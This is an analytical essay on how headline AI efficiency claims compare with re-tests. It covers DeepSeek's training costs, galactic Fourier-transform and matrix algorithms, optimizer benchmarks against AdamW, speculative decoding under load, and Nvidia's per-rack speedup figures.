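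That comparison is reasonable, but other outlets then repeated the estimates without their conditions. Wccftech added the two sums and reported costs about four hundred times higher than the markets had first perceived. Tom's Hardware put DeepSeek's real spending on AI at well over $500 million, and OODA Loop put the servers at about $1.3 billion. By June 2026, The Monexus (2026) was describing the $944 million as a yearly cost, largely for research salaries and experiments, and putting the "true spend" above $2 billion.

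These totals describe a collection of chips that two companies used for many purposes. SemiAnalysis estimated the collection at around 50,000 chips, according to TechSpot. If all of them had been used for V3's final training run, it would have taken about 56 hours, ignoring differences between the chips and the difficulty of using so many at once. Dividing the price of the whole collection by the cost of using it for 56 hours gives a large multiple, but that multiple doesn't measure any understatement by DeepSeek.

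Developing V3, including the failed designs and trial runs, must have cost between $5.6 million and those billions, but there is no good public estimate.

In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training R1 had cost $294,000. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, explained that this came on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Before rounding, the two costs add up to about $5.9 million, so the "$6 million" that news reports had attached to R1 in January was about right for the final runs, though nobody outside DeepSeek could have known that at the time.

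Heise's *Deepseek-R1* then dropped the new figure's condition as well. It reported that training the model cost just $294,000 and described this as significantly lower than previous estimates, as though it replaced the $6 million figure. According to Parameter, DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100 chips, an older and more restricted type, in preparatory work.

The R1 figure also shows why it helps to check the reported conditions against the total. *DeepSeek says R1 model training cost only $294,000* (2025), from Investing.com, reports that the training used 512 H800 chips for 80 hours. That is 40,960 chip-hours, or about $82,000 at $2 an hour, which leaves more than $200,000 unexplained. Unless DeepSeek assumed a much higher hourly price, the $294,000 probably includes other stages of the work.

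The relevant cost depends on the forecast. A company that copies a published design and already has the staff and chips might pay about $5.6 million for the computing time of a V3-sized run. A new company that has to discover its own design would pay far more. Neither number measures how many chips the industry will buy, which is what Nvidia's shareholders cared about.

### Why a better growth rate isn't a faster program

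Some headline claims have no multiple because they describe how the number of operations in a calculation grows with the size of its input. The clearest recent example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into the frequencies that make it up. MRI scanners, audio software and phones rely on it, and so do the convolutions in *FlashFFTConv*. Since 1965 the standard method has been the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which takes on the order of n log n operations for n samples. The actual count is approximately c × n log n, where c is a constant. Mathematicians who study growth rates ignore c because it stops mattering when n is large enough, but at the input sizes a real program handles, c can matter more than the growth rate.

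In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated Fourier transform algorithm with a slightly lower growth rate. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, gives the saving as a factor of log n to the power 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, that is about one operation in three trillion. The whole transform takes fewer than a hundred million operations, so the algorithm saves less than one. Cook called the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now", and wondered whether the improvement would grow.

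In November, Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, built on several other people's constructions to prove a saving of a factor of (log n)^0.00302. At a million samples, that is just under 1% if the constants are equal. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the power is one half, which reduces the number of operations to about n times the square root of log n. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the theorem applies to linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The theorem also shows that no such circuit can do fundamentally better.

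For n = 2²⁰, or about a million samples, log n is 20 and its square root is 4.47. If the constant factors were the same, the new method would need about 4.5 times fewer operations than the FFT.

Nobody knows whether the constants are the same. They are small for the familiar kind of algorithm. Yao and Liu cite a method by Alman and Rao that takes 15/4 × n log n arithmetic operations, or about 79 million for a million samples. According to Maier, OpenAI's paper gives no explicit constants for the new method and no implementation. If the new constant is k times the old one, the new method takes fewer operations only when the square root of log n exceeds k, which means n must be larger than 2 to the power k². If k is 5, the threshold is about 34 million samples. If k is 10, it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ samples, which is more than any computer can store.

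The constants in this kind of work can be far worse than that. Yao and Liu's method combines 11,640 copies of a basic building block, and the resulting pieces act on as many as 20¹¹⁶⁴⁰ coordinate axes. An input of a million samples has at most 20 axes. OpenAI's November method has a different design, so we can't infer its constant from this example, but the example does show that a proof of a better growth rate may not yield a useful program.

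Linear-circuit size also leaves out the time spent fetching data from memory and moving it around, which Maier notes takes up most of the running time of real FFT programs. Fu and colleagues had already found that models using FFT-based convolutions ran slower than well-optimised transformers, despite having a better growth rate than the usual transformer, because the FFT made poor use of the chips. The 7.93x speedup came from reorganising the calculation to suit the hardware, and it is larger than the 4.5x that the new theorem would give at a million samples with equal constants.

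Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" when it beats the alternatives only on inputs larger than anyone will ever encounter. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) describes an extreme case, OpenAI's new algorithm for satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Below 10 to the power 10²⁵ variables, the algorithm runs an exhaustive search, so its realised speedup over that search is 1x on any real problem.

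Results about matrix multiplication are more likely to mislead AI forecasters, because it makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier 2026) covers OpenAI's November result that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices can grow as about n^2.25. The method taught in schools grows as n³. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is 1,000 times n^2.25, but it would be a serious mistake to use that ratio in a forecast without knowing the constant factors.

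The theorists' excitement still isn't hype, because they were trying to improve the growth rate. A related OpenAI result on multiplying whole numbers saves a factor of log n to the power 2⁻¹⁸², and commentators made fun of how small that is. But Harvey (2026), who helped find the earlier record-holding method, calls it a "gobsmackingly enormous improvement" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, because the previous advances in the growth rate were far smaller.

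Practical gains are still possible. vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) describes most, but not all, recent AI-discovered algorithms as galactic, meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. The simplest test is whether anyone has published a program with running times on inputs of a realistic size.

### Common substitutions

In announcements, AI companies also often compare their methods with ones that competitors have already replaced, or a whole rack of chips with a smaller machine, as Nvidia has done for its largest systems. Both comparisons are easy to correct with division if the announcement gives enough detail. The baseline and rack examples in the table are invented, as are the component and peak examples above.

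| The headline gives | The forecast needs | How to convert | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gain for one component | The gain for the whole system | Apply Amdahl's law, using the component's share | 8x on 20% of the time becomes 1.21x |
| A peak | An average | Add up the time over the real mix of work | "Up to 8x" becomes 2.0x over five kinds of request |
| The cost of the final training run | The cost of the whole programme | Add research, trial runs and staff; no formula exists | V3's $5.6 million leaves out all the earlier research |
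| A gain over an old baseline | The gain over the best current method | Divide by the gain that the current method already has over the old one | 4x over a method that others have since beaten by 2.5x becomes 1.6x |
| A gain for a whole rack | The gain per chip | Divide by the ratio of chip counts, then compare prices and power use | A 64-chip rack that does 24x the work of an 8-chip server gives 3x per chip |
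| A better growth rate | A shorter running time | Find the constants, or a timed program | The new Fourier result gives 4.5x at a million samples only if the constants are equal |

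## How often claims of cheaper training survive a re-test

The best evidence on how much of an efficiency claim holds up comes from optimizers. Researchers often announce new ones, most use the same baseline (AdamW), and anyone with enough chips can rerun the comparison. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists ten new optimizers with the speedups their inventors claimed. Eight claimed 2x, one 1.4x and one 3x. Yet until 2025, developers of large models mostly stayed with AdamW, so either they were passing up a large saving or the claims were too high.

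### AdamW and ten rivals

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the changes computed for that parameter from the training data, and scales each adjustment according to how large those changes have recently been. Some rivals, such as MARS, make small changes to this method. Others, such as Muon, SOAP and Kron, use the fact that a language model stores most of its parameters in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A few strong patterns usually dominate the change computed for a matrix, and Muon evens out the change so that every pattern has about the same strength.

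Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training text from 1 to 8 times the standard amount, which is about 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla ratio).

The team tuned every optimizer with the same care. An optimizer's most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. For each optimizer, the team changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the model's error, and repeated this until nothing helped. They did this full search for six combinations of model size and data, and a shorter search for six more. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best settings from the smaller runs. They checked one prediction, for AdamW, with a full search, and the predicted settings did almost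 as well as the best ones they found.

To turn errors into speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's error at different amounts of data. If another optimizer reaches a given error after 10 billion tokens and the curve implies that AdamW needs 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3x.

No optimizer did better than 1.4x. The matrix-based ones did best, with their largest gains on the smallest model and about 1.3x on the middle sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters the gain was only about 1.1x. The variants that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2x. For a 2x claim, the retained share at 1.4x is

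ln 1.4 / ln 2 = 0.336 / 0.693 = 49%

and at 1.1x it is 0.095 / 0.693 = 14%.

Even the 1.1x may overstate the savings, because it counts tokens and not time. Matrix-based optimizers do extra arithmetic at every step. Good software can keep this below 10% of the step time, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel the gain. The 1.2-billion-parameter models also scored about the same on ten tests of language and reasoning, averaging 67.0 with Muon and 67.2 with AdamW.

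Much of the gap between the claims and these results comes from poorly tuned baselines. Many optimizer papers used an AdamW baseline trained with a recipe from GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to 2x faster on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore beat the old recipe by 2x and still be no faster than a well-tuned AdamW. A developer still using the old recipe could have halved its training compute by switching optimizers, but it could have done the same by changing only the learning rate.

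A careful team can still end up with a weak baseline by accident. The Sophia paper, one of those with a 2x claim, tuned AdamW's learning rate, but the training software didn't fully shuffle the text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise be. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters. The SOAP paper, one of the few to run a separate search for its baseline's settings, claimed only 1.4x, which was the closest of the claims to the re-test result.

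### A second benchmark with a different winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned each method carefully. They trained about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters. They agree with Wen and colleagues on several points, including the importance of lowering the learning rate almost to zero by the end of training, but they ranked the optimizers differently. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW, performed much better than the other optimizers they tested, including Muon.

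Wen and colleagues think the two studies' results differ mainly because of batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each adjustment. Small batches make the adjustments noisier, and AdEMAMix and MARS both work by averaging out noise. Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens in the experiments they tuned most thoroughly, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Batch sizes were much closer for the 720-million-parameter models, which Semenov and colleagues trained with about a million tokens per batch. For those models, Wen and colleagues point to tuning. They had found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best on a model of similar size, while Semenov and colleagues had reused rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models.

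This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the disagreement, and nobody seems to have settled it by running both setups side by side. Forecasters should probably treat the ranking as unknown and rely more on the benchmarks' shared finding that well-tuned alternatives beat AdamW by modest amounts.

Semenov and colleagues also re-tested SOAP at close to the original paper's scale, using a model with 583 million parameters. They changed the original setup by letting the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, using a stronger weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero), and removing an extra term from the error that training minimises. With these changes, AdamW beat SOAP. In their other tests, SOAP was ahead in short runs, and AdamW caught up or overtook it in some of the longer ones. Two careful re-tests of SOAP's 1.4x claim therefore disagree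 about whether there is any gain.

### Earlier re-tests and a competition

Optimizer claims were failing re-tests before most of these methods existed. According to Wen and colleagues, a 2021 study by Schmidt and colleagues found that the best optimizer depended on the task and that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups.

Also in 2021, Nado and colleagues published *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, which examined LARS and LAMB, two optimizers designed for large batches. Large batches let more chips work on a model at once. The paper found that older, general-purpose optimizers matched or beat both when tuned for the same tasks.

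In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested many published improvements to the transformer in one shared setup and found that most made no meaningful difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later measured, on small models, the effect of several changes to the transformer since 2017 and found that most reduce computation by a factor of less than 1.5.

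In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour and colleagues tested several "efficient" training methods, including the optimizers Lion and Sophia, on two older kinds of language model, BERT and T5. Each method got the same computing budget as a standard baseline. The gains vanished once the baseline's learning rate fell fully by the end of the run. Three years later, Wen and colleagues found that the result for Lion and Sophia still held on newer models. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and occasionally a little faster, and Sophia gave no significant gain.

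One response to this was AlgoPerf, a public benchmark that Nado helped to build. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced it, says that new algorithms face a "cycle of hype and abandonment". *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of AlgoPerf's first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. The organisers ran every entry on identical machines and timed how long it took to reach a target quality on each of eight tasks, such as translation, speech recognition and reconstructing medical scans. In the main contest, each entry got only five tries at its settings per task, so an optimizer that needs a lot of tuning would do badly.

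The winner, a matrix-based method called Distributed Shampoo, took about 28% less time on average than the tuned baseline, a close relative of AdamW, according to the published times. That is a speedup of about 1.39x. In a second contest, which allowed no outside tuning, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%.

Speedups varied widely around the average. Distributed Shampoo was 2.3 times as fast as the baseline on the task of predicting molecular properties, but only 1.05 times as fast on one of the speech tasks. An announcement based on the same runs could truthfully have said "up to 2.3x". AlgoPerf didn't re-test any particular headline claim, so its results can't show what share of a claimed gain survives. It does show that a matrix-based method can beat a strong baseline by a useful margin when outsiders do the timing.

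### Muon reaches the frontier

Muon is the clearest success among the new optimizers. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, reports that the leading open models released since 2025 with published recipes use it as their main optimizer, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These three models have 355 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, with 32 to 49 billion active for each token, and were trained on 15.5 to 32 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites faster convergence and better stability as the reasons for choosing Muon. DeepSeek still uses AdamW for a few parts of the model, such as the embedding layer.

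Adoption is strong evidence that Muon gives some benefit at full scale, because these companies had a lot to lose if it didn't. It is much weaker evidence of how large the benefit is. On a run like DeepSeek-V3's, which used $5.6 million of chip time, a 1.1x gain saves about $0.5 million, so switching can make sense even if the 2x claim is badly wrong.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, provides some direct evidence at larger sizes. It compares the optimizers on models with 3 billion and 8 billion active parameters, trained on 3 trillion and 1 trillion tokens respectively. Muon reached a lower error than AdamW. It also stayed stable with much larger batches, where AdamW got worse. Larger batches don't by themselves reduce the number of operations, but they let a company spread the work over more chips and finish sooner.

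This is some evidence against a prediction by Wen and colleagues, who extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters trained at the standard data ratio. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the Nvidia team's model with 8 billion active parameters saw about six times as much data per active parameter as the prediction assumes, and its batches had tens of millions of tokens, where Wen and colleagues typically used around half a million. Still, anyone who had extended the falling trend in a straight line would have expected developers to avoid Muon, but they adopted it.

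The Nvidia results are less clear-cut on tests of ability. The Muon model with 8 billion active parameters scored higher on coding (an average of 63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The team also used a formula to carry learning rates over from one optimizer to another. This takes less compute than tuning each optimizer separately, but Wen and colleagues say it is less fair.

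One re-test does support the original claim. *Muon* (2025) found that Muon needs only 48% to 52% of AdamW's operations to reach the same error, and that the saving grows slightly with model size. That is a gain of 1.9x to 2.1x, or a retained share of 94% to 106%. This study also used a formula to carry settings over from AdamW, whereas Wen and colleagues searched for each optimizer's settings separately. Wen and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for small models, because a weak baseline would explain the larger gain and there is no obvious explanation for the smaller one. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) still cites the 2x figure as something earlier work had shown.

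All of these comparisons concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with Muon. Larger models reach this point with less pretraining data per parameter.

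The researchers explain this with a ratio. A model gives every possible next token a score, and fine-tuning shifts the scores. The ratio is the gap between the right token's score and the wrong ones, divided by the spread among the wrong ones. The higher it is, the more easily the model's answer survives the shift. Muon produces a higher ratio than AdamW when data is scarce, but a lower one when data is plentiful. The researchers prove a version of this only for a very simple model after a single adjustment, and support it with simulations. If the pattern holds at the frontier, where data is very plentiful, a real saving in pretraining could make the finished product worse. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek all chose Muon, which is some evidence against a large loss of quality, though they may not have run the comparison.

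Muon's advantage over AdamW also shrinks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that Muon stayed stable with larger adjustments to the model's weights than AdamW could reliably handle. Tuning AdamW narrowed Muon's advantage, and matching the size of the two optimizers' adjustments removed it.

New claims now use Muon as the baseline. Apte proposes weakening the weight decay as the learning rate falls, and reports that a model with 932 million parameters then reaches the same error in 30% fewer steps (264,000 instead of 374,000), a headline factor of 1.42x. Both versions used identical settings, so the baseline didn't get its own search for the best weight decay. Both also let the learning rate fall only to 10% of its peak, which Semenov and colleagues had found to be a weak choice for AdamW. Thinking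 Machines Lab uses a similar rule for its Inkling model and reports that it keeps the parameters at a stable size, but that isn't a measurement of speed. The 1.42x could hold up, but the comparison has several of the features that Wen and colleagues warn about.

### Gains that grow with scale

Small re-tests understate some methods because of how error falls as computation rises. Researchers usually find that the part of the error that training can remove follows a power law:

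removable error = a × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation, and a and α are constants that depend on the method. Suppose a new method has constants a′ and α′. To match what the old method achieves with computation C, it needs an amount C′ that satisfies a′ × C′^(−α′) = a × C^(−α). Solving for C′ gives the gain:

C / C′ = k × C^(1 − α/α′)

where k is another constant. If α and α′ are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If α′ is larger, the gain grows with C. For example, if α is 0.08 and α′ is 0.10 (invented values), the gain grows as C^0.2. A method that saves 2x in a small test would then save about 8x with a thousand times more computation.

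*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, was larger for a harder target. On models with up to 29 million parameters, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the fitted curves gives about 77x at 2017 computing budgets. For 2023 budgets, the paper estimates 352x for the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer. Both estimates depend heavily on the fitted exponents, so they are much less certain than the measured gains.

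If someone in 2017 had claimed a 77x efficiency gain for the transformer, and a sceptic had re-tested it on tiny models and found 7.9x, the retained share would have been 48% on a log scale. That is almost the same as for Muon at its best in the tests by Wen and colleagues. The sceptic's measurement would have been accurate, but so would the original claim at the scale it described.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* considered whether better methods change the exponents, and judged the effect negligible because allowing for it barely changed its statistical model's fit to the historical data. The newer paper measures the exponents directly in controlled experiments, which is better evidence that they can differ, but its models are far smaller than those in the historical data.

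An optimizer's advantage may not grow with scale as the transformer's did. In the same experiments, the advantage of Adam (the method that AdamW refines) over plain gradient descent stayed about the same at every scale tested. Wen and colleagues found that the gains of newer optimizers over AdamW shrink with model size. The evidence so far suggests that a small re-test is likely to understate the gains from a new architecture more than those from a new optimizer, but this is a weak rule because it rests on one clear architecture case.

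In the same paper, the improvements measured one at a time multiply to an expected 21.7x gain over the LSTM, but the researchers got 7.9x when they applied them together. That is 67% of the expected gain on a log scale, even though the same team made all the measurements with the same setup. Several of the changes probably fix the same weakness, so each one helps less once another is in place.

### Claims and re-tests side by side

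The table lists the cases where both the headline factor and the re-test are specific enough to compare. The last two rows use a small or separate measurement in place of an announced factor, to show how misleading it would be as a headline.

| Claim | Headline factor | Re-test | Realised factor | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muon over AdamW | 2x | Wen and colleagues, 130 million parameters | At most 1.4x | At most 49% |
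| Muon over AdamW | 2x | Wen and colleagues, 1.2 billion parameters | 1.1x | 14% |
| Muon over AdamW | 2x | *Muon* | 1.9x to 2.1x | 94% to 106% |
| SOAP over AdamW | 1.4x | Wen and colleagues, 1.2 billion parameters | 1.1x | 28% |
| SOAP over AdamW | 1.4x | Semenov and colleagues, 583 million parameters | Below 1x | Below 0% |
| MARS over AdamW | 2x | Wen and colleagues | Under 1.2x on average | Under 26% |
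| Sophia over AdamW | 2x | Wen and colleagues, under 500 million parameters | About 1x | About 0% |
| Transformer over LSTM, easy target | 7.9x | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, harder target | 29x | 163% |
| Several improvements, multiplied | 21.7x | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, applied together | 7.9x | 67% |

The median of the seven optimizer rows is around a quarter. This is a rough estimate because five of the rows come from a single benchmark, and any unusual choices in that benchmark would skew all five.

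The choice of which optimizers to re-test also biases the table. A proper re-test takes thousands of training runs, so researchers choose methods that are popular or that they suspect are overrated. Wen and colleagues tested five of the ten optimizers on their list of claims. If they picked the ones they doubted, the other claims may hold up better. The bias could also run the other way, since an optimizer that fails for the first few people who try it may be abandoned before anyone publishes a re-test.

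The other problem is that the test runs were small. By the usual approximation for training compute, the largest runs by Wen and colleagues took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Counting only active parameters, Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 9 × 10²⁴, roughly 2,000 to 7,000 times as much. The largest runs in the Nvidia paper took about 5 × 10²², still less than a fiftieth of Kimi K2's compute.

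Frontier models are also trained on 480 to 700 tokens per active parameter, which is 24 to 35 times the standard ratio. Wen and colleagues mostly tested no higher than 8 times the standard ratio. In their tests, the advantage of matrix-based optimizers grew with more data per parameter and shrank with larger models. Frontier models are much larger and use much more data per parameter, so a forecaster can't tell from these re-tests whether 1.1x is too high or too low for a model like Kimi K2.

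## How often claims of cheaper serving survive deployment

Re-tests of optimizers differ mostly in the size of the gain, partly because the models' sizes and training data differ. In serving, load can turn a gain into a loss on the same chip with the same model. Load means how many requests the chip handles at once and how fast each user expects an answer. The clearest evidence comes from speculative decoding, which several teams have measured at many loads.

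### Guessing ahead and checking

Normally a language model makes a full pass through its parameters for every token it writes. Speculative decoding tries to get several tokens out of each pass:

1. A cheap drafting method guesses the next few tokens, often three.
2. The large model processes all the guesses in one pass and works out what it would have written at each position.
3. The system accepts the guesses in order until one fails a statistical test, then discards that one and everything after it.
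4. The large model adds one token of its own, so every pass produces at least one token even if all the guesses were wrong.

The test is designed to give the same distribution of answers as the large model would give alone, so a bad draft should slow the output but not make it worse. The drafts can come from a separate small model, from extra layers on top of the large one (as in the popular method EAGLE), or from phrases copied from earlier in the text (n-gram drafting).

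Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, give the standard formula for the speedup:

speedup = (1 − α^(k+1)) / ((1 − α) × (kc + 1))

Here k is the number of guesses, α is the chance that the large model accepts each one, and c is the time for one drafting step divided by the time for one pass of the large model. In their tests with separate draft models, a 70-billion-parameter model accepted 75% of guesses on school maths problems and c was about 12.5%. With three guesses, the formula gives a 2.0x speedup. Drafting helps less when the large model is itself fairly small. An 8-billion-parameter model accepted more guesses, 81%, but c was about 37.5%, so the formula gives only 1.4x.

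The formula assumes that checking four tokens takes as long as producing one, which is roughly true while the chip is waiting on memory. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, the chip took 4 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.016 milliseconds to do one user's arithmetic. Checking three guesses and producing the model's own token takes four times the arithmetic, or 0.064 milliseconds per user. This example assumes that each pass yields 2.25 tokens, the average Liu and colleagues measured for one 8-billion-parameter model, and ignores drafting time.

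| Users on the chip | Time per token, no drafts | Time per token, with drafts | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 ms | 1.8 ms | 2.25x |
| 62 | 4 ms | 1.8 ms | 2.25x |
| 125 | 4 ms | 3.6 ms | 1.1x |
| 250 | 4 ms | 7.1 ms | 0.56x |

With one user, the extra arithmetic needed to check guesses runs on units that would otherwise be idle. With 250 users, no units are idle, and the chip spends much of its time checking guesses that it then throws away. The break-even point is about 140 users. On real chips, the shift from gain to loss is more gradual but follows the same pattern.

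### Speculative decoding on a busy chip

Most papers on speculative decoding tested research prototypes with one request at a time. Liu and colleagues instead used vLLM, which companies use to serve models, on Nvidia H100 chips. With EAGLE drafts on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the speedup on maths problems fell from 1.73x when a chip processed one request at a time to 1.21x when it processed 128 together (a batch size of 128). If 1.73x were the headline, the retained share at the larger batch size would be 35% on a log scale.

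More elaborate drafts did worse under load. Some versions of EAGLE guess a branching tree of possible continuations. On one 8-billion-parameter model, a tree of 21 guesses sped up a single request 1.85x, compared with 1.65x for a simple chain of three. By a batch size of 64, the tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every non-reasoning task the team tried, while the chain was still faster. Single-request results alone would have favored the version that did worse under load.

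Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, found a steeper fall. They ran a coding agent on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model in vLLM. EAGLE-3, a later version of EAGLE, gave more than 2.5x at a maximum batch size of 1 and was slower than ordinary decoding once the maximum passed 32. They explain the loss with an approximate formula for the time saved at each step:

time saved ≈ D × ((1 − ρ) × t_A − t_V)

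Speculative decoding saves time when the model accepts a guessed token, but the model has to check every guess. On an idle chip, checking takes almost no time, so there is a net saving. On a full chip, checking a token takes about as long as generating it, so accepted guesses save almost nothing and each rejected guess wastes about the time it takes to generate a token. The method then loses time whenever the model rejects any guesses, and in this test it rejected 53% of EAGLE-3's.

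The rejection rate can't explain why the two studies disagree. Liu and colleagues also tested EAGLE-3 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which rejected about 58% of guesses on maths problems, but the simple chain stayed ahead at a batch size of 64. The studies differed in the task and in how they set the batch size, and the 64-request test ran on a different serving engine. Wang and colleagues were introducing a replacement for EAGLE-3, which gave them a reason to choose a setting where it performs poorly. But the EAGLE-3 paper also reported a fall, from 1.3x at a batch size of 2 to 0.7x at 48 in vLLM, so their result isn't an outlier.

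*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports a result between these. On models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, EAGLE-3 gave speedups of 1.13x to 1.30x at batch sizes from 4 to 64, averaged over five runs. N-gram drafting on the 14-billion-parameter model gave a 1.30x speedup at a batch size of 4 and broke even at 64. But it more than halved the speed for a single request, so a light load isn't always favourable either.

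In Verma's figures for a fixed model on one H100, processing one request at a time cost $7.96 per million output tokens. Running as many requests at once as the chip could handle cost $0.063, about 127 times less. A 2x speedup measured with one request therefore halves the $7.96 cost, which no busy service would pay because it would process many requests together.

### Meta's contrary result

*Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), by Meta's GenAI and infrastructure teams, reports speedups of 1.4x to 2.0x at large batch sizes in the company's production system. The gain for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was larger at large batch sizes than at small ones, but the gain for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, shrank as the batch grew, as in the other studies.

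One possible reason is text length. When texts are long, the chip spends much of its time reading each user's KV cache, so memory bandwidth can still limit its speed and leave computing capacity unused, even with many users. Meta's engineers say their results only partly confirm this explanation.

They also put much more work into the system than a researcher testing a public tool would. They trained better drafting layers, which raised the output of each pass of the 8-billion-parameter model to 2.78 tokens, from 2.29 with the original EAGLE. They chose the shape of the draft according to the batch size, and rearranged the software so the chip was busy 94% of the time. They compared the result with Meta's own engine running without drafts, a baseline outsiders can't re-run.

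The same idea can give 0.7x in a general-purpose engine and 1.4x or more in one that a large company has tuned for it. Forecasters should expect the biggest AI companies to get more out of a published method than the first independent re-test shows, and smaller companies to get less.

Switching speculation off when the chip is busy would avoid the losses, but adaptive modes that do this can still slow serving. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JS²*, found that these modes in two popular engines slowed serving by 4.9% to 34.9% even when they weren't using drafts, because the software still ran its drafting code. Their own system cut the slowdown to between 0.6% and 3.7%.

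All these studies compare speeds at the same batch size. A company may instead promise each user a certain speed and fit as many users on the chip as it can. In the worked example, no user can get more than 250 tokens a second without drafts, because each token takes 4 milliseconds. If the service promises 500 tokens a second, the chip can serve about 70 users with drafts and none without them.

*InferenceX v2*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), reports that a form of speculative decoding cut the cost of serving DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens in one setup, a 4.4x improvement. It also reports that the improvement is smaller at large batch sizes.

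### Graphics chips and ordinary processors

Hardware claims have a similar history. In the late 2000s, many papers reported that graphics chips (GPUs) ran scientific programs 10 to 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors (CPUs). In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Lee, Kim and colleagues tuned 14 common routines, such as sorting and image filtering, for both kinds of chip. The GPU was on average 2.5 times as fast. For a claim of 100x, that is a retained share of 20% on a log scale.

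Lee and colleagues all worked at Intel, which sold the CPUs. The blogger mrb objected that they had compared a recent Intel chip with a two-year-old Nvidia one that was two generations behind. The objection is fair for the 2.5x figure, but a newer GPU would not have closed the gap to 100x. They also report that their code was at least as fast as the best published versions for both chips, so bad GPU code doesn't seem to explain their result.

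In 2010, a forecaster who cut the 100x claims to 2.5x would have been roughly right about those programs, but badly wrong to conclude that GPUs would never matter much, because they later became the standard hardware for AI.

### Nvidia's 30x

At its 2024 developer conference, Nvidia said the GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 of its new Blackwell chips so they can work as one, would run AI models up to 30x faster than the H100. The following month, SemiAnalysis pointed out that Nvidia had compared a bad case for the H100, using 8-bit numbers, with a reasonable case for Blackwell, using 4-bit numbers.

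The 30x figure appeared again in April 2025, in results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own measurements under shared rules. Nvidia's *Speed Demon* announced that the rack had up to 30x the throughput of an older system on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The rack had nine times as many chips as the older system, which had eight H200s. A more technical post by Nvidia gives the gain per chip as up to 3.4x. It also compares eight Blackwell chips with eight H200s, with gains from 1.6x for generating images to 3.1x for a chatbot that must respond quickly. Only Nvidia and its partners submitted results on the 405B test.

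On a log scale, 3.4x is 36% of 30x, and the whole gap comes from dividing by the number of chips.

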